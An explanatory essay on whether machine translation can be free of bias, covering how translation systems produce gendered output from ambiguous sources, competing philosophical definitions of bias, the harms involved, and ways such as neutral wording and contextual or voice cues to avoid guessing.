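# Can machine translation be free of bias?

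## How machine translators work

Machine translation automatically converts text from one language, the source language, into another, the target language. It can distort the text. For *A decade of gender bias in machine translation* (2025), Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues entered two Finnish sentences into the popular translation services Google Translate and DeepL on 20 February 2025: "Hän on lääkäri. Hän on sairaanhoitaja." The output was "He is a doctor. She is a nurse."

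Finnish has a single pronoun, *hän*, for both "he" and "she". The source doesn't specify the gender of the doctor or the nurse. The English translation adds a gender for each, and both follow the stereotype about who does which job. "She is a doctor. He is a nurse" would have been just as faithful, and singular "they" would have added no gender.

Researchers have known about this behavior for more than a decade. Savoldi and colleagues retell a story from the historian of science Londa Schiebinger, who presented the problem to experts from Google and elsewhere at a Harvard workshop. The experts listened for about 20 minutes and then said, "We can fix that!" Ten years after she published the story, Savoldi and colleagues reviewed 133 papers on gender in machine translation, found the problem still there, and argued that it has no simple technical fix. How far a fix could go depends on where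 in the process the extra detail comes in.

### Three generations of systems

Phrase-based statistical systems were the standard until the mid-2010s. Developers train them on parallel text, which is the same content in two languages, matched sentence by sentence, such as the records of a bilingual parliament. The system counts how often short phrases in the source language line up with phrases in the target language. A separate component learns which word sequences are common in the target language, using text in that language alone. To translate a sentence, the system cuts it into pieces of a few words, looks up candidate translations for each piece, and searches for the combination and order with the best total score. It translates one sentence at a time, and the component that checks fluency usually considers only about five words at once. A "she" at the start of a long sentence therefore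 has little effect on how the system translates a noun at the end.

Neural encoder-decoder systems replaced them. These also learn from parallel text, but they use a single network for the whole job. The encoder turns the source sentence into lists of numbers, and the decoder then writes the translation word by word, with each word depending on the whole source sentence and on the words already written. Early versions read the sentence in order. Later ones added attention, a mechanism that weighs every source word at each step. Attention then became the basis of the transformer, the network design that also underlies today's chatbots. A "she" anywhere in the sentence can now determine whether "doctor" is translated as masculine or feminine. But most of these systems still translate each sentence in isolation, so they can't use a "she" in the previous sentence. Of the 133 papers that Savoldi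 and colleagues reviewed, 118 also worked with single sentences.

Large language models (LLMs) are general text generators that can translate, among many other tasks. Developers first train them to predict the next word, mostly in text written in a single language, and then train them further to follow instructions. At that later stage, some developers mix in a measured amount of parallel text, which pairs sentences with their translations. Savoldi and colleagues describe this approach as a strong rival to purpose-built neural translators.

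An LLM can take in a whole document at once, along with instructions and background. For the 2026 WMT, the yearly machine translation contest, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each document with the organizers' instructions (*In the Blind*, 2026). In some runs they added five worked examples and an English description of the video or screenshot that went with the text. The description could reveal, for example, that the doctor on screen is a woman. A cue is anything in the text or the situation that shows which reading is meant, and each generation of machine translators has been able to use cues from further away than the last.

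### From probabilities to one translation

The principle underneath is the same in all three generations. Write x for the source sentence and y for a possible translation. The system estimates P(y|x), the probability of y given x, and a further step called decoding turns those probabilities into one output text. Neural systems and LLMs build the estimate word by word:

P(y|x) = P(y₁|x) × P(y₂|y₁, x) × P(y₃|y₁, y₂, x) × …

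Take the English sentence "I am tired." French adjectives agree with the speaker's gender, so there are two obvious translations. Suppose they are the only two, with these invented probabilities:

| Candidate translation | Speaker | P(y\|x) |
|---|---|---|
| Je suis fatigué. | a man | 0.6 |
| Je suis fatiguée. | a woman | 0.4 |

Both translations begin with "Je suis" and differ only in the last word. If decoding always picks the most probable candidate, the output is masculine every time. If it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, the same model gives a masculine output six times in ten. Real systems cannot list every possible French sentence, so they build the output step by step. Many use beam search, which keeps a handful of the best partial sentences at each step.

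Bayes' rule helps explain where the translations' probabilities come from when the source gives no cue about gender. It states that P(y|x), the probability of translation y given source sentence x, is proportional to P(x|y) × P(y). Here P(x|y) is the probability of the source sentence given the translation, and P(y) is how likely the translation is as a sentence in its own right. "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor" both translate back into Finnish as "Hän on lääkäri", so P(x|y) is about the same for both. They differ in P(y), which reflects how often each kind of sentence occurs in the text the system learned from. Classic phrase-based systems estimated P(x|y) and P(y) separately. Later systems estimate P(y|x) directly, but the same relation holds among the probabilities.

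Decoding has become more elaborate since the days of beam search. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, describe a system that has GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each translate a document eight times. After the first attempt, each prompt shows the model its latest translation and asks for a better one. In their notation, attempt t is a draw from

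y⁽ᵗ⁾ ~ p(· | I⁽ʳ⁾, y⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, I(x))

where I(x) is the original request with the source text, y⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ is the previous attempt and I⁽ʳ⁾ is the request to improve it. Gemini 3.5 Flash then acts as judge. It compares the eight candidates from each model in pairs, in both orders, and the two winners go through a final round against the other model's candidates. The whole procedure takes 142 comparisons per document.

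The judge does better than chance, but not by much. Wu and colleagues tested it on sets of eight translations that people had already scored. It picked the top-scored translation 20% of the time for English to Chinese and 36% of the time for English to Russian, compared with 12.5% for random choice. The judge is instructed to prefer the more accurate and more natural translation. Without a cue about the speaker, "fatigué" and "fatiguée" are equally accurate, so the choice depends on which one the judge rates as more natural.

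Selection can also go wrong in ways unrelated to gender. Kanojia and colleagues pooled up to 26 machine translations of each of 3,277 documents and used automatic quality scores to pick one. Their language check flagged 154 of the picks as the wrong language, though nine were false alarms in which the checker mistook Indonesian for Malay. Of 198 documents meant for Kazakh, 51 came out in Russian. The scoring models had ranked fluent Russian above correct Kazakh, and the errors clustered in languages with a neighbor that had far more training data.

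### What different languages make a translator specify

Finnish, Turkish and Basque are genderless languages. They have words like "mother", but they use the same pronoun for "he" and "she", and their articles and adjectives do not change with a person's gender. English marks gender mainly on pronouns, so "the doctor" could be anyone until a "he" or "she" appears. Languages with grammatical gender, such as Italian, German, Spanish and French, mark it much more widely. In German, a doctor is *der Arzt* if male and *die Ärztin* if female, and in Italian, a tired man is *stanco* and a tired woman is *stanca*.

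Because of these differences, the direction of translation matters. When "she" is translated from English into Finnish, it becomes *hän*, which doesn't indicate gender. In the other direction, the translator has to choose an English pronoun, though the Finnish source may not indicate the person's gender. Translating from English into Spanish can require several such choices. Savoldi and colleagues give the example "The professor helped the kid." In Spanish the professor can be *profesor*, *profesora* or the newer gender-neutral *profesore*, and the kid can be *niño*, *niña* or *niñe*, which makes nine combinations for one English sentence. If neither the text nor its context indicates gender, the ambiguity can't be resolved, and the translator has to guess or find a wording that avoids specifying it.

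Forms of address raise the same difficulty. French has an informal *tu* and a formal *vous*, German has *du* and *Sie*, and modern English has only "you". The blog post *More on AI Translation* (languagehat, 2025) repeats an example from the literary translator Daniel Hahn, the French line "T'es fatigué, toi?" The natural English is "Are you tired?", which doesn't show that the person addressed is male or that the speaker is being informal. In the novel Hahn was translating, the informality mattered because the characters had been more formal with each other until then. A translator working into French who has only "Are you tired?" and knows it is meant for one person must choose between *tu* and *vous* and between *fatigué* and *fatiguée*, which gives four ordinary translations.

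### What people use in late 2026

In August 2025, Sheets (2025) reported in *New AI-powered live translation and language learning tools in Google Translate* that people translate around a trillion words a month across Google's translation and search tools. Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* puts the 2026 figure at over a trillion, for billions of users.

In December 2025 Google began using its Gemini models for text translation in Google Translate, first in the United States and India and between English and nearly 20 languages. In February 2026 it updated the app to work more like an assistant instead of giving a single answer, according to Slator's *Google Updates Translate with AI-Powered Context and Interactive Features* (2026). In January 2026 OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Translate, according to Primetel's *Google redefines AI translation with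 the launch of TranslateGemma* (2026). The distinction between translation services and chatbots has therefore largely disappeared. The Finnish result from February 2025 describes Google Translate before it began using Gemini.

Dranch (2025) reports in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* that LLMs outscored the neural engines of the time, including Google Translate and DeepL, on every task in the 2025 contest. Gemini 2.5 won most often in human evaluation.

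WMT (2026) planned to have people rate every system submitted to its 2026 contest. Many entries combined several LLMs in elaborate ways, but the program listed in Machine Translate's *WMT26* (2026) also includes a Northern Sami system built from dictionaries and translation rules. Annotators marked the errors in each translation and gave it a score from 0 to 100. Kanojia and colleagues recomputed the results from the released ratings for 16 language pairs and 44 systems. Human translation from scratch came first. Human post-editing, where a person corrects machine output, came second under one way of averaging the scores and eighth, below six of the competing systems, under another. The exact ranks mean little, because the human translations covered only six of the 16 pairs and different systems were rated on different texts. Still, the best systems now seem to score about as well as some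 professional human work.

Machine translators are less reliable when the text depends on a picture or a recording. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 88.6 on text-only documents and 74.7 on documents with video or screenshots.

*Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) later repeated the test with newer models on 20 of the contest's language pairs, using other AI models as judges instead of people. The first column shows the average of the scores from two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a Qwen model, and the second shows the scores from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

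| System | DeepSeek and Qwen as judges | GPT-OSS as judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.6 | 83.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 89.5 | 81.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.2 | 81.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.1 | 79.2 |
| Hy-MT3-30B-A3B | 85.6 | 81.1 |
| Microsoft Translator | 66.5 | 67.0 |

DeepSeek's model grades its own translations in the first column, and its lead over GPT-6.1 Sol shrinks from about three points to under two with another judge. Tencent also has an interest in how well its Hy-MT3 scores. The gap between Microsoft Translator and every other system in the table is much harder to attribute to biased judging, since it is at least 12 points under either set of judges.

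High scores like these do not show how a system handles *hän*. Tencent found that 21% of its previous model's translations of real-world texts omitted or added something, and that Hy-MT3 cut that share by 74%. Better training evidently removes many such errors. But a judge who sees only the Finnish sentence cannot mark "He is a doctor" wrong, because the English is fluent and the person may be a man.

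## What counts as bias in a translation

The Finnish pronoun "hän" can mean "he" or "she", so anyone who calls "He is a doctor" a biased translation of "Hän on lääkäri" must mean something other than that it is wrong. Under some definitions, a translator is biased if it always picks the same French word for "river", while under others it is biased only if someone is disadvantaged by the choice.

The word "bias" entered English in the 1500s, and its modern senses come from lawn bowls, as the philosopher Thomas Kelly explains in *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022). Makers put lead in one side of each ball, and this bias always pulled the ball off a straight path toward the same side. A biased translation also departs from some standard, but that standard is much harder to identify than a straight path.

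### Three definitions

*We need to talk about bias in machine translation* (Měchura, 2022) defines bias as an automated system's tendency to make unjustified assumptions, however mild the consequences. Měchura's Slator article, *Bias in Machine Translation*, adds that the system makes the same kind of assumption repeatedly. By these definitions, a system is biased if the target language requires a detail that neither the source nor its context supplies, and the system keeps filling it in the same way. Irish, for example, has *tú* for one person and *sibh* for several. The major systems Měchura tried mostly translated "you" as singular, which is bias in this sense even though it insults nobody.

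The word "unjustified" needs defending, because the system does have a reason for its choice. Suppose it chooses the masculine because "student" was masculine in 75% of its training examples. Měchura replies that this only predicts what the user means, and that the prediction will be wrong about a quarter of the time. People can reasonably act on worse odds, but they usually know they are guessing, while the user of a translator sees a finished sentence with no sign that the gender was a guess.

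Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), reserved the word "bias" for systems that systematically and unfairly discriminate against some people in favor of others. They call discrimination unfair if it denies someone a good or an opportunity, or gives them a bad outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. Bias must be both systematic and unfair. A glitch that hurts one person once is not systematic, and the Irish singular is not unfair to anyone. A translator that writes "I am tired" in the masculine for every user meets both conditions, because women have to correct their sentences and men do not.

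Kelly gives the broadest definition of bias, a "systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness". A review of his book in Public Discourse (2023) illustrates this with a criminal court, whose standard is to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. A judge who assumes that defendants of one race are probably guilty is biased because the resulting mistakes go in one direction, unlike occasional mistakes caused by faulty evidence. The norm must be genuine, not just whatever is usual. People can therefore agree about everything a system does but disagree about whether it is biased if they disagree about which norm is genuine.

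Critics think Kelly's definition is too broad. *Bias*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, gives the example of a basketball referee who misunderstands a rule and misapplies it equally to both teams. The referee departs from the rules systematically but seems incompetent, not biased. Similarly, a translator that always uses the Spanish *billón*, which means a million million, for the English "billion" is wrong by a factor of a thousand every time. Most people would call that an error rather than bias. Kelly accepts that such examples sound odd but answers that he is refining the concept for theoretical use, which may mean departing from ordinary usage in borderline cases.

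Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, gives a rival account in which bias is whatever settles a choice that the evidence leaves open. Human vision, for instance, relies on the assumption that light comes from above, so people see certain flat shaded circles as bumps. Without some such assumption, they could not settle on any interpretation. Johnson's definition is close to Měchura's without the word "unjustified". Under it, a translator that always turns *hän* into "she" would be as biased as one that always writes "he", and only one that chose at random or avoided choosing would be unbiased. Berker (2025), by contrast, argues in *Comments on Kelly* against recognizing any neutral sense of "bias".

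Kelly's *In Defense of Bias* (2025) replies to Johnson that many typical cases of bias are not best understood as choices that the evidence leaves open. An example from Savoldi and colleagues supports him. In an Italian sentence, the speaker recalls wanting since boyhood to be "un ballerino sexy", a sexy male dancer, in a music video. On 11 August 2024, both DeepL and Google Translate made the dancer female in German, although the Italian is explicitly masculine. ChatGPT (with GPT-4) and Gemini Advanced kept the dancer male. Měchura holds that gender bias occurs only where the text does not determine the gender. That seems too narrow, because two systems followed the stereotype here even though the text did determine it.

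### Random errors, ambiguity and translationese

All three definitions require a pattern, which separates bias from random error. Suppose a system translates n sentences about doctors of unknown gender and makes k of them masculine. Let q be the masculine share that the chosen norm calls for. The lean is then

b = k/n − q

A system that produces the right share of masculine translations, q, on average will still miss it by chance in a sample of n sentences, typically by about √(q(1 − q)/n). If q is 0.5, that comes to 16 percentage points for 10 sentences and 1.6 points for 1,000. Six masculine doctors out of 10 are then little evidence of a lean, while 600 out of 1,000 are strong evidence of a masculine one. If q were 0.7, the same 600 would indicate a feminine lean.

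It can be hard to tell which bias a translation reflects. Savoldi and colleagues had DeepL, Google Translate, GPT-4 and Gemini Advanced translate "The girl met with her partner" and "The boy met with his partner" into German, French and Italian. The girl's partner was masculine in all 12 translations, and the boy's partner was masculine in 10 of 12. A general masculine default explains most of these results better than an assumption that couples are heterosexual. That assumption does fit the girl's results and the boy's two feminine partners, which both came from Google Translate.

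Kelly argues in *Some Surprising Truths about Bias* that a person's social environment can make them biased even if they reason impeccably. By the same argument, a machine translation system could become biased by perfectly learning the patterns in its training text.

Ambiguity is different from bias and depends on both the sentence and the pair of languages. The Finnish sentence "Hän on lääkäri" ("he or she is a doctor") is ambiguous when translated into English but not into Turkish, another genderless language. Bias lies in how the translator handles the ambiguity. A translator who writes "they" or asks who the doctor is handles it without favoring either gender.

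Translationese is the set of features that distinguish translated text from text first written in the same language. It is harder to separate from bias because it is also systematic. Spanish speakers usually leave out the pronoun *yo* ("I"), since the verb already shows who is speaking. A translation from English that keeps *yo* in sentence after sentence is accurate and grammatical but sounds foreign. Measured against natural Spanish, it is biased in Kelly's sense. It is not biased in Měchura's sense, because the translator has not invented any missing detail, and it is biased in Friedman and Nissenbaum's sense only if it leaves someone worse off.

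### Four test cases

The table applies the definitions to four cases, with separate entries in the second case for one doctor and for a thousand doctors. The last two columns use Kelly's definition with different norms. The accuracy norm is to convey what the source says and add nothing. The respect norm is to avoid demeaning people.

| What the translator does | Unjustified assumption | Unfair discrimination | Departure from accuracy | Departure from respect |
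|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes *rivière* for "river" | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Makes one doctor of unknown gender masculine | Too few to tell | Too few to tell | Too few to tell | Too few to tell |
| Makes a thousand such doctors masculine | Yes | Probably | Yes | Probably |
| Translates sexist texts faithfully | No | Disputed | No | Yes |
| Softens sexist texts | No | Disputed | Yes | No |

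Měchura gives the example of translating "river" into French. A *fleuve* flows into the sea and a *rivière* flows into another river, but it is often unclear from an English text which one is meant. A machine translator that always writes *rivière* will get some rivers wrong, always by calling a *fleuve* a *rivière*. Readers of a geography textbook would mind this error, but someone translating a love song might reasonably prefer whichever word rhymes.

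In the doctor example, Měchura contrasts a human translator who once fails to ask about someone's gender with software that repeats the assumption a thousand times. A fair coin would produce a masculine doctor half the time, so a single case is no evidence of how the choice was made. A thousand in a row are evidence, but not necessarily of a strong preference in the model. As with "fatigué", a slight preference is enough if decoding always picks the likelier form. The pattern also doesn't have to come from any one translator. If a thousand people each translated one sentence and wrote "he", no individual would have shown a pattern, but their translations as a whole would lean heavily masculine. Kelly allows that a whole can be biased even when its parts are not.

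Whether the translations of the thousand sentences about doctors are biased also depends on the norm used to judge them. In German, the masculine *Arzt* was until recently the ordinary word for a doctor whose sex the speaker didn't know. By that convention, using *Arzt* in all thousand sentences is correct. Měchura reports that the convention is losing favor because people suspect it makes some professions seem to belong to men, and Savoldi and colleagues cite psychological research that supports this suspicion. Someone who accepts this evidence will consider the same translations biased toward men.

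The sexist text might say, "Women are too emotional to be surgeons." A faithful translation adds nothing, so it is unbiased by the standard of accuracy. A historian needs that accuracy, as does a woman who wants to know what her employer wrote about her. But if a company publishes the sentence in 20 languages, the translator has helped to demean women in 19 more. Kelly's treatment of roles applies here. A judge who is convinced before the trial that the defendant is guilty is biased, while a witness who is convinced because she saw the crime is not. Similarly, a court interpreter has to repeat an insult exactly, while someone adapting an advertisement for another country may have good reason to cut it, and people use the same machine translator for both jobs.

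Now suppose the translator softens the sentence to "Surgery can be emotionally demanding." No reader would feel demeaned, but the woman with the sexist employer would lose her evidence. A translator that did this regularly would be biased by the standard of accuracy. If it softened insults to women but not insults to men, it would also break the rule of treating like cases alike, which Kelly sees behind many accusations of bias.

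These last two cases support an argument that some bias is unavoidable:

1. Accuracy and respect are both genuine norms for translators.
2. Some source texts demean people.
3. An accurate translation of such a text demeans them too, and a translation that does not demean them is inaccurate.
4. So a translator with any consistent policy for such texts systematically departs from one norm or the other.

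The first premise is the most open to attack, because a translator reports someone else's words, and reporting an insult is not the same as insulting someone. This objection is strong for a court interpreter, whose listeners know who is speaking, but weaker for an advertisement, whose readers may not know it is a translation. If only one of the norms applies to each job, the conflict disappears, but the translator then has to work out which job it is doing.

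A biased translation can even be the right one. Public Discourse describes a basketball referee who learns that terrorists will kill his family unless he fixes a game. His calls are biased, and he ought to make them. Outside philosophy, though, calling something biased usually implies that it should be changed. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* gives the example of a bank whose algorithm refuses loans to members of a minority more often than to others. The algorithm predicts repayment accurately, because discrimination in schools, housing and jobs has left the minority poorer. People who accept all of these facts can still disagree about whether the algorithm is biased, and those who call it biased imply that someone should do something about it.

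### Who is harmed, and how

Anyone making such a demand should describe the harm. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) follows earlier work in distinguishing representational from allocational harm. Representational harm occurs when a system portrays a social group unfavorably, demeans it or fails to recognize that it exists. Examples include "He is a doctor. She is a nurse" and a translator that offers only masculine and feminine forms for a non-binary person. Allocational harm occurs when a system unfairly distributes resources or opportunities, such as loans or jobs.

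Poor service for some groups, such as giving Kazakh readers translations in Russian, is hard to classify in this scheme. Many people would call it allocational harm, but Blodgett and colleagues classed unequal performance as representational harm. The practical difference is whether someone loses time, money or an opportunity because of it, for example if a Kazakh speaker misses a deadline after getting the instructions in Russian.

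Blodgett and colleagues read 146 papers on bias in language technology, eight of them about machine translation. They complained that the papers seldom explained which behavior was harmful, in what way, to whom and why. About a third had no apparent ethical motivation and often focused on performance instead, and 16% gave only a vague motivation or none. Thirty papers cited allocational harm as a reason for the work, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Authors also used the same label for different problems. "Racial bias" could refer to how a system scored sentences containing African American names, which puts the people described in the text at risk, or to how it scored tweets written in African-American English, which puts the writers at risk.

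In the Finnish example, one complaint about "He is a doctor. She is a nurse" is that it repeats a stereotype to every reader. Another is that it may misgender a particular doctor or nurse. Swapping the pronouns would address the first complaint, but it would misgender more people wherever most doctors are men and most nurses are women. A developer who tries to "reduce gender bias" without specifying which harm they mean could therefore make one of them worse.

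### "We can fix that"

Five years later, Savoldi and colleagues found a similar gap in work on translation. They searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology, for titles and abstracts that mentioned translation or rewriting together with gender or bias. By their last search, on 11 December 2024, they had found 308 papers. They discarded 175 as off topic, and two of the researchers divided up the remaining 133 and recorded 11 features of each.

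Of the 133 papers, 108 explicitly concern gender bias. Only 58 of those discuss possible harm to disadvantaged groups, and the other 50 treat bias as a matter of data or differences between languages. Of all 133 papers, 105 treat gender as binary. Forty use people to evaluate bias, mostly as expert judges of the output, and just 12 survey the users it might affect. Fifty-one propose a remedy, but none is clearly best.

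The choice of archive probably explains part of this. The ACL Anthology mainly publishes technical research, and a translation scholar or sociologist writing about harm would usually publish elsewhere. Savoldi and colleagues also checked the proceedings of a leading conference on fairness in computing, but found only one paper on the subject. Their figures therefore reflect engineers' work on gender bias better than scholarship as a whole.

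They also conclude that researchers have no consensus on what an unbiased system would be or whether anyone could build one, and that asking whether bias can be fixed may be the wrong question. The experts in a story Schiebinger published in 2014 were more confident, saying "We can fix that!" Her complaint at the time was fairly specific. Machine translators defaulted to masculine pronouns because "he" was more common on the web. The experts had some reason for confidence if they took "that" to mean the pronoun.

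There is still a good case for treating much of the problem as technical. Turning the *ballerino* into a woman is wrong by any norm discussed here, and two of the four systems already avoided it in 2024. People who disagree about the ideal can often still agree on what would be an improvement. If one system makes every doctor of unknown gender masculine and another does so 60% of the time, the second is closer to the right share for anyone who sets q below 0.8, so a person who wants equal numbers and a person who wants 70% men should both prefer it. Savoldi and colleagues reject the idea of a single, definitive technical fix, but that leaves room for many partial ones. They report, for example, promising results when LLMs were given brief instructions and a few examples to produce gender-neutral Italian.

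When users want different things, engineering cannot determine which preference a system should follow. Savoldi and colleagues cite a survey in which people disagreed about how to translate English neopronouns (newer pronouns such as "xe"). A good enough system could follow any of their preferences, but it would need to be told which one. Měchura says in the Slator article that bias is solvable "at a price": the software must ask users what they mean. That works well when users are writing about themselves, but someone reading a Finnish news story about a doctor may not know whether the doctor is a man or a woman.

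## Why a translator sometimes has to guess, and how guessing can be avoided

In a 1959 essay on translation, the linguist Roman Jakobson wrote that languages differ essentially "in what they must convey and not in what they may ..." English speakers may mention that a doctor is a woman, or address her with special politeness, but English grammar doesn't make them do either. German grammar makes speakers choose between *Arzt* and *Ärztin* to mark the doctor's gender, and between *du* and *Sie* to mark politeness.

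Měchura, who quotes Jakobson, classes a language as high-detail or low-detail separately for each kind of information. English is low-detail for most job titles and for "you", but high-detail for "he" and "she". Czech speakers often drop the subject pronoun, so "chce přijít" means "wants to come", and anyone translating it into English has to add "he" or "she". The difficulty arises whenever a text is translated from a language that is low-detail on some point into one that is high-detail on it.

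A translation system can also create the need to guess. In 2022, Google Translate turned the polite German "was haben Sie getan?" ("what have you done?") into the casual Czech "co jsi udělal?", although Czech also has a polite form. According to Měchura, Google probably translated the German into English first, where "you" doesn't show politeness, and then had to guess when translating into Czech. Direct translation would have avoided that guess, but the system would still have had to guess the gender of the person addressed, because *udělal* implies a man and the German doesn't indicate gender.

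### From missing details to guesses

Měchura's argument that a translator sometimes has to guess has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The source text leaves out a detail.
2. The target language requires that detail.
3. Nothing in the context supplies it.
4. The translator returns only one translation.
5. So the translator has to guess.

Without context, the English sentence "I am your new doctor" has six possible German translations. The English doesn't specify the speaker's gender, the number of people addressed or how formal the speaker is with them. In German, the noun for "doctor" depends on the speaker's gender, and the word for "your" depends on the other two details, although the formal word is the same for one person and for several.

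| Who the doctor is talking to | The doctor is a man | The doctor is a woman |
|---|---|---|
| One person, informally | Ich bin dein neuer Arzt. | Ich bin deine neue Ärztin. |
| Several people, informally | Ich bin euer neuer Arzt. | Ich bin eure neue Ärztin. |
| One or more people, formally | Ich bin Ihr neuer Arzt. | Ich bin Ihre neue Ärztin. |

Each of the six translations is perfect in some situation, so a translator who can give only one has to choose. General knowledge helps in choosing a row. Doctors normally address adult patients formally, so the bottom row is probably right, though a pediatrician talking to a child would use the top one. General knowledge helps much less in choosing a column, because employment figures show only how likely each one is.

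Unresolvable ambiguities don't have to make a translator biased, although *A taxonomy of bias-causing ambiguities in machine translation* (Měchura, 2022) concludes that they "inevitably lead to biased translations." The same paper counts a translator as biased only if its choices are not random. A translator that tossed a fair coin for every doctor whose gender can't be determined from the text would guess every time but, over many doctors, favor neither gender.

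Tossing a coin would give about half of all doctors the wrong gender. The translator would also have to toss it once per person rather than once per mention, or the same doctor could be a man in one paragraph and a woman in the next. Whether this is better than a default based on employment figures depends on what one considers a fair guess. But the option of tossing a coin shows that the four premises establish only that someone must guess. To conclude that the translation is biased, we need a further premise, that real systems guess one way more often than the other.

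That premise is about how particular systems behave, and Měchura offers some evidence for it. In early 2022, all the major translators put "I am happy" in the masculine in languages where the adjective shows gender. DeepL made the speaker of "I am a student" male in French, German and Czech, but female in Russian. These are single sentences, and the systems have since changed, but the Russian result still shows that grammar alone doesn't explain which gender DeepL chose. All four languages required it to choose one, so the difference must come from something else, such as the training data.

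A translator can avoid guessing if any one of the four premises is made false. The first is the easiest to change, since whoever writes the source can add the missing detail. Měchura mentions experiments in which researchers added "Sir" or "she said" to a sentence to push the translator toward one reading. Someone using a chatbot can mention that she is a woman. This only works for people who know that the German translation depends on that detail, and many people use a translator because they don't know the target language.

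### Wording that avoids the choice

The German noun *Arzt* is gendered, but a translator can avoid using it. The doctor could say "Ich übernehme ab heute Ihre ärztliche Betreuung", which means "From today I am taking over your medical care" and suits a man or a woman. Changing "your medical care" to "the medical care here" would also remove the choice between formal and informal address. So the second premise is false of many sentences, even though it is true of many words. The reworded sentence is stiffer, though, and has drifted from the original, which was a plain introduction.

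Native speakers find several ways to do this. Lauscher, Nozza and colleagues (2023), in *What about em?*, asked people to translate "Liam received a good grade, so they were happy", where "they" means Liam. German has no established neutral pronoun for one person. The German speakers' answers included these four solutions:

| Method | Second half of the German sentence | Literal meaning |
|---|---|---|
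| Repeat the name | also war Liam glücklich | so Liam was happy |
| Leave out the pronoun | und war deshalb froh | and was therefore glad |
| Use a general noun | deshalb war die Person glücklich | so the person was happy |
| Use a new pronoun | deswegen freut dey sich | so *dey* is glad |

Leaving out the pronoun produces ordinary German, and few readers would notice that the translator had avoided anything. The new pronoun *dey* is much more conspicuous, and so are the new noun endings some German writers use. They put an asterisk or a colon between the stem and the feminine ending, as in *Lehrer:in* for a teacher of any gender. The doctor's sentence would become "Ich bin Ihr:e neue:r Ärzt:in." Měchura thinks translation tools should offer such forms as a third option next to masculine and feminine, but warns that they stand out and that not everyone likes them. The doctor's sentence no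 longer specifies a gender, but a patient who reads it may well conclude that the doctor has opinions about gendered language, which nobody could conclude from the English.

Researchers test this skill with GeNTE, a collection of English sentences with Italian translations, and with mGeNTE, which adds more target languages. Only some of the English sentences make the person's gender clear. A good system keeps the gender in those and uses neutral wording in the rest, so a system that neutralizes everything will not do well. In Savoldi and colleagues' review, the LLMs that did well at neutral Italian were given instructions and examples, so a user who pastes in only a sentence may not get the same results.

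The commercial services of a few years ago were unreliable even when the source was explicitly gender-neutral. Lauscher and colleagues wrote 164 English sentences, such as "Olivia found eir ring", using eight sets of pronouns: "he", "she", "they", the neopronouns "xe" and "ey", and three newer sets built on a noun, an emoji and the digit 0 respectively. They translated the sentences into Danish, French, German and Italian with Google Translate, Bing and DeepL, and into Farsi with only the first two. Native speakers of each language then checked the translations.

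The services handled "they" best of the neutral pronouns. When they translated it as an existing singular pronoun, that pronoun was neutral 65% of the time. But only half of the Italian translations of sentences with "they" were grammatical. The services copied *xe* and *ey* into the translation unchanged about 58% of the time, and when they translated these pronouns, they chose a gendered pronoun in 56% of cases. In German, Olivia's ring became "einen Eir-Ring", which treats the pronoun *eir* as a name.

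A smaller test in the other direction is more damaging, because ambiguity can't excuse the results. Danish has recently gained a neutral pronoun, *hen*, which can be translated into English as "they", so the translator doesn't have to guess. Yet none of the three services ever used "they" for *hen*, and in roughly 72% of cases they wrote "he". These tests predate Google's move to Gemini.

Neutral wording isn't always what people want, either. Lauscher and colleagues also surveyed people they reached through groups such as Queer in AI, and fewer than 50 took part in the main phase. The survey offered four policies: avoid pronouns, copy the original pronoun, translate it into one with a matching identity, or list several pronouns. Translating into a matching pronoun was the most popular, but there was no consensus. Some participants used "they" in English and only a gendered pronoun such as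 *er* ("he") in their native language. Translating "they" as *er* could be right for such a person, but a translator would have to be told that.

### Cues from the document, the picture and the voice

Whether the third premise holds depends on how much text the translator can read at once. Suppose the doctor's letter continues, "I am the first woman to run this clinic." An LLM that reads the whole letter can choose *Ärztin*, while a system that translates one sentence at a time still has to guess. Longer context resolves many ambiguities that look unresolvable, provided the system uses it.

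Pictures can help in the same way. Měchura observed in 2022 that a human translator can look at the speaker, while machine translators had only the text. Some now have more, since systems in the 2026 WMT contest also had to handle video and screenshots. But a picture is a weaker cue than the word "woman", because it shows only what someone looks like.

The same is true of a voice, which has become an important cue now that people translate live speech. The written English sentence "I have become a student" doesn't show the speaker's gender, but Italian requires *diventata* for a woman and *diventato* for a man. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) examines how speech translation systems make this choice. The researchers had two designs translate recorded English into Spanish, French and Italian, and counted how often words referring to the speaker had the right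 gender.

| Design | Feminine words correct | Masculine words correct |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 77–81% | 91–94% |
| Conformer | 39–50% | 73–77% |

For feminine words, the Conformer systems did no better than chance. The Transformer did much better, which suggests that it was using the speaker's voice. To check, Conti and colleagues first removed the audio and measured which form the rest of the model rated more likely. When one woman said "become", the model without audio gave the masculine *diventato* a relative probability of 0.85. With the audio, it gave the feminine *diventata* 0.99.

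They then masked small parts of the recording to find out which sounds mattered. Masking at most a fifth of the most influential parts reversed the chosen gender in 37% to 47% of cases. The most influential frequencies were the resonances that also distinguish one vowel from another. These are higher than the pitch of the voice, which researchers had assumed such systems mainly rely on. The word whose sound mattered most was often "I". When the masking removed these cues, the Transformer switched from feminine to masculine far more often than the reverse. In Spanish, for example, it changed 61% of its feminine choices and 19% of its masculine ones. It evidently defaulted to the masculine when it lacked evidence of a woman's voice.

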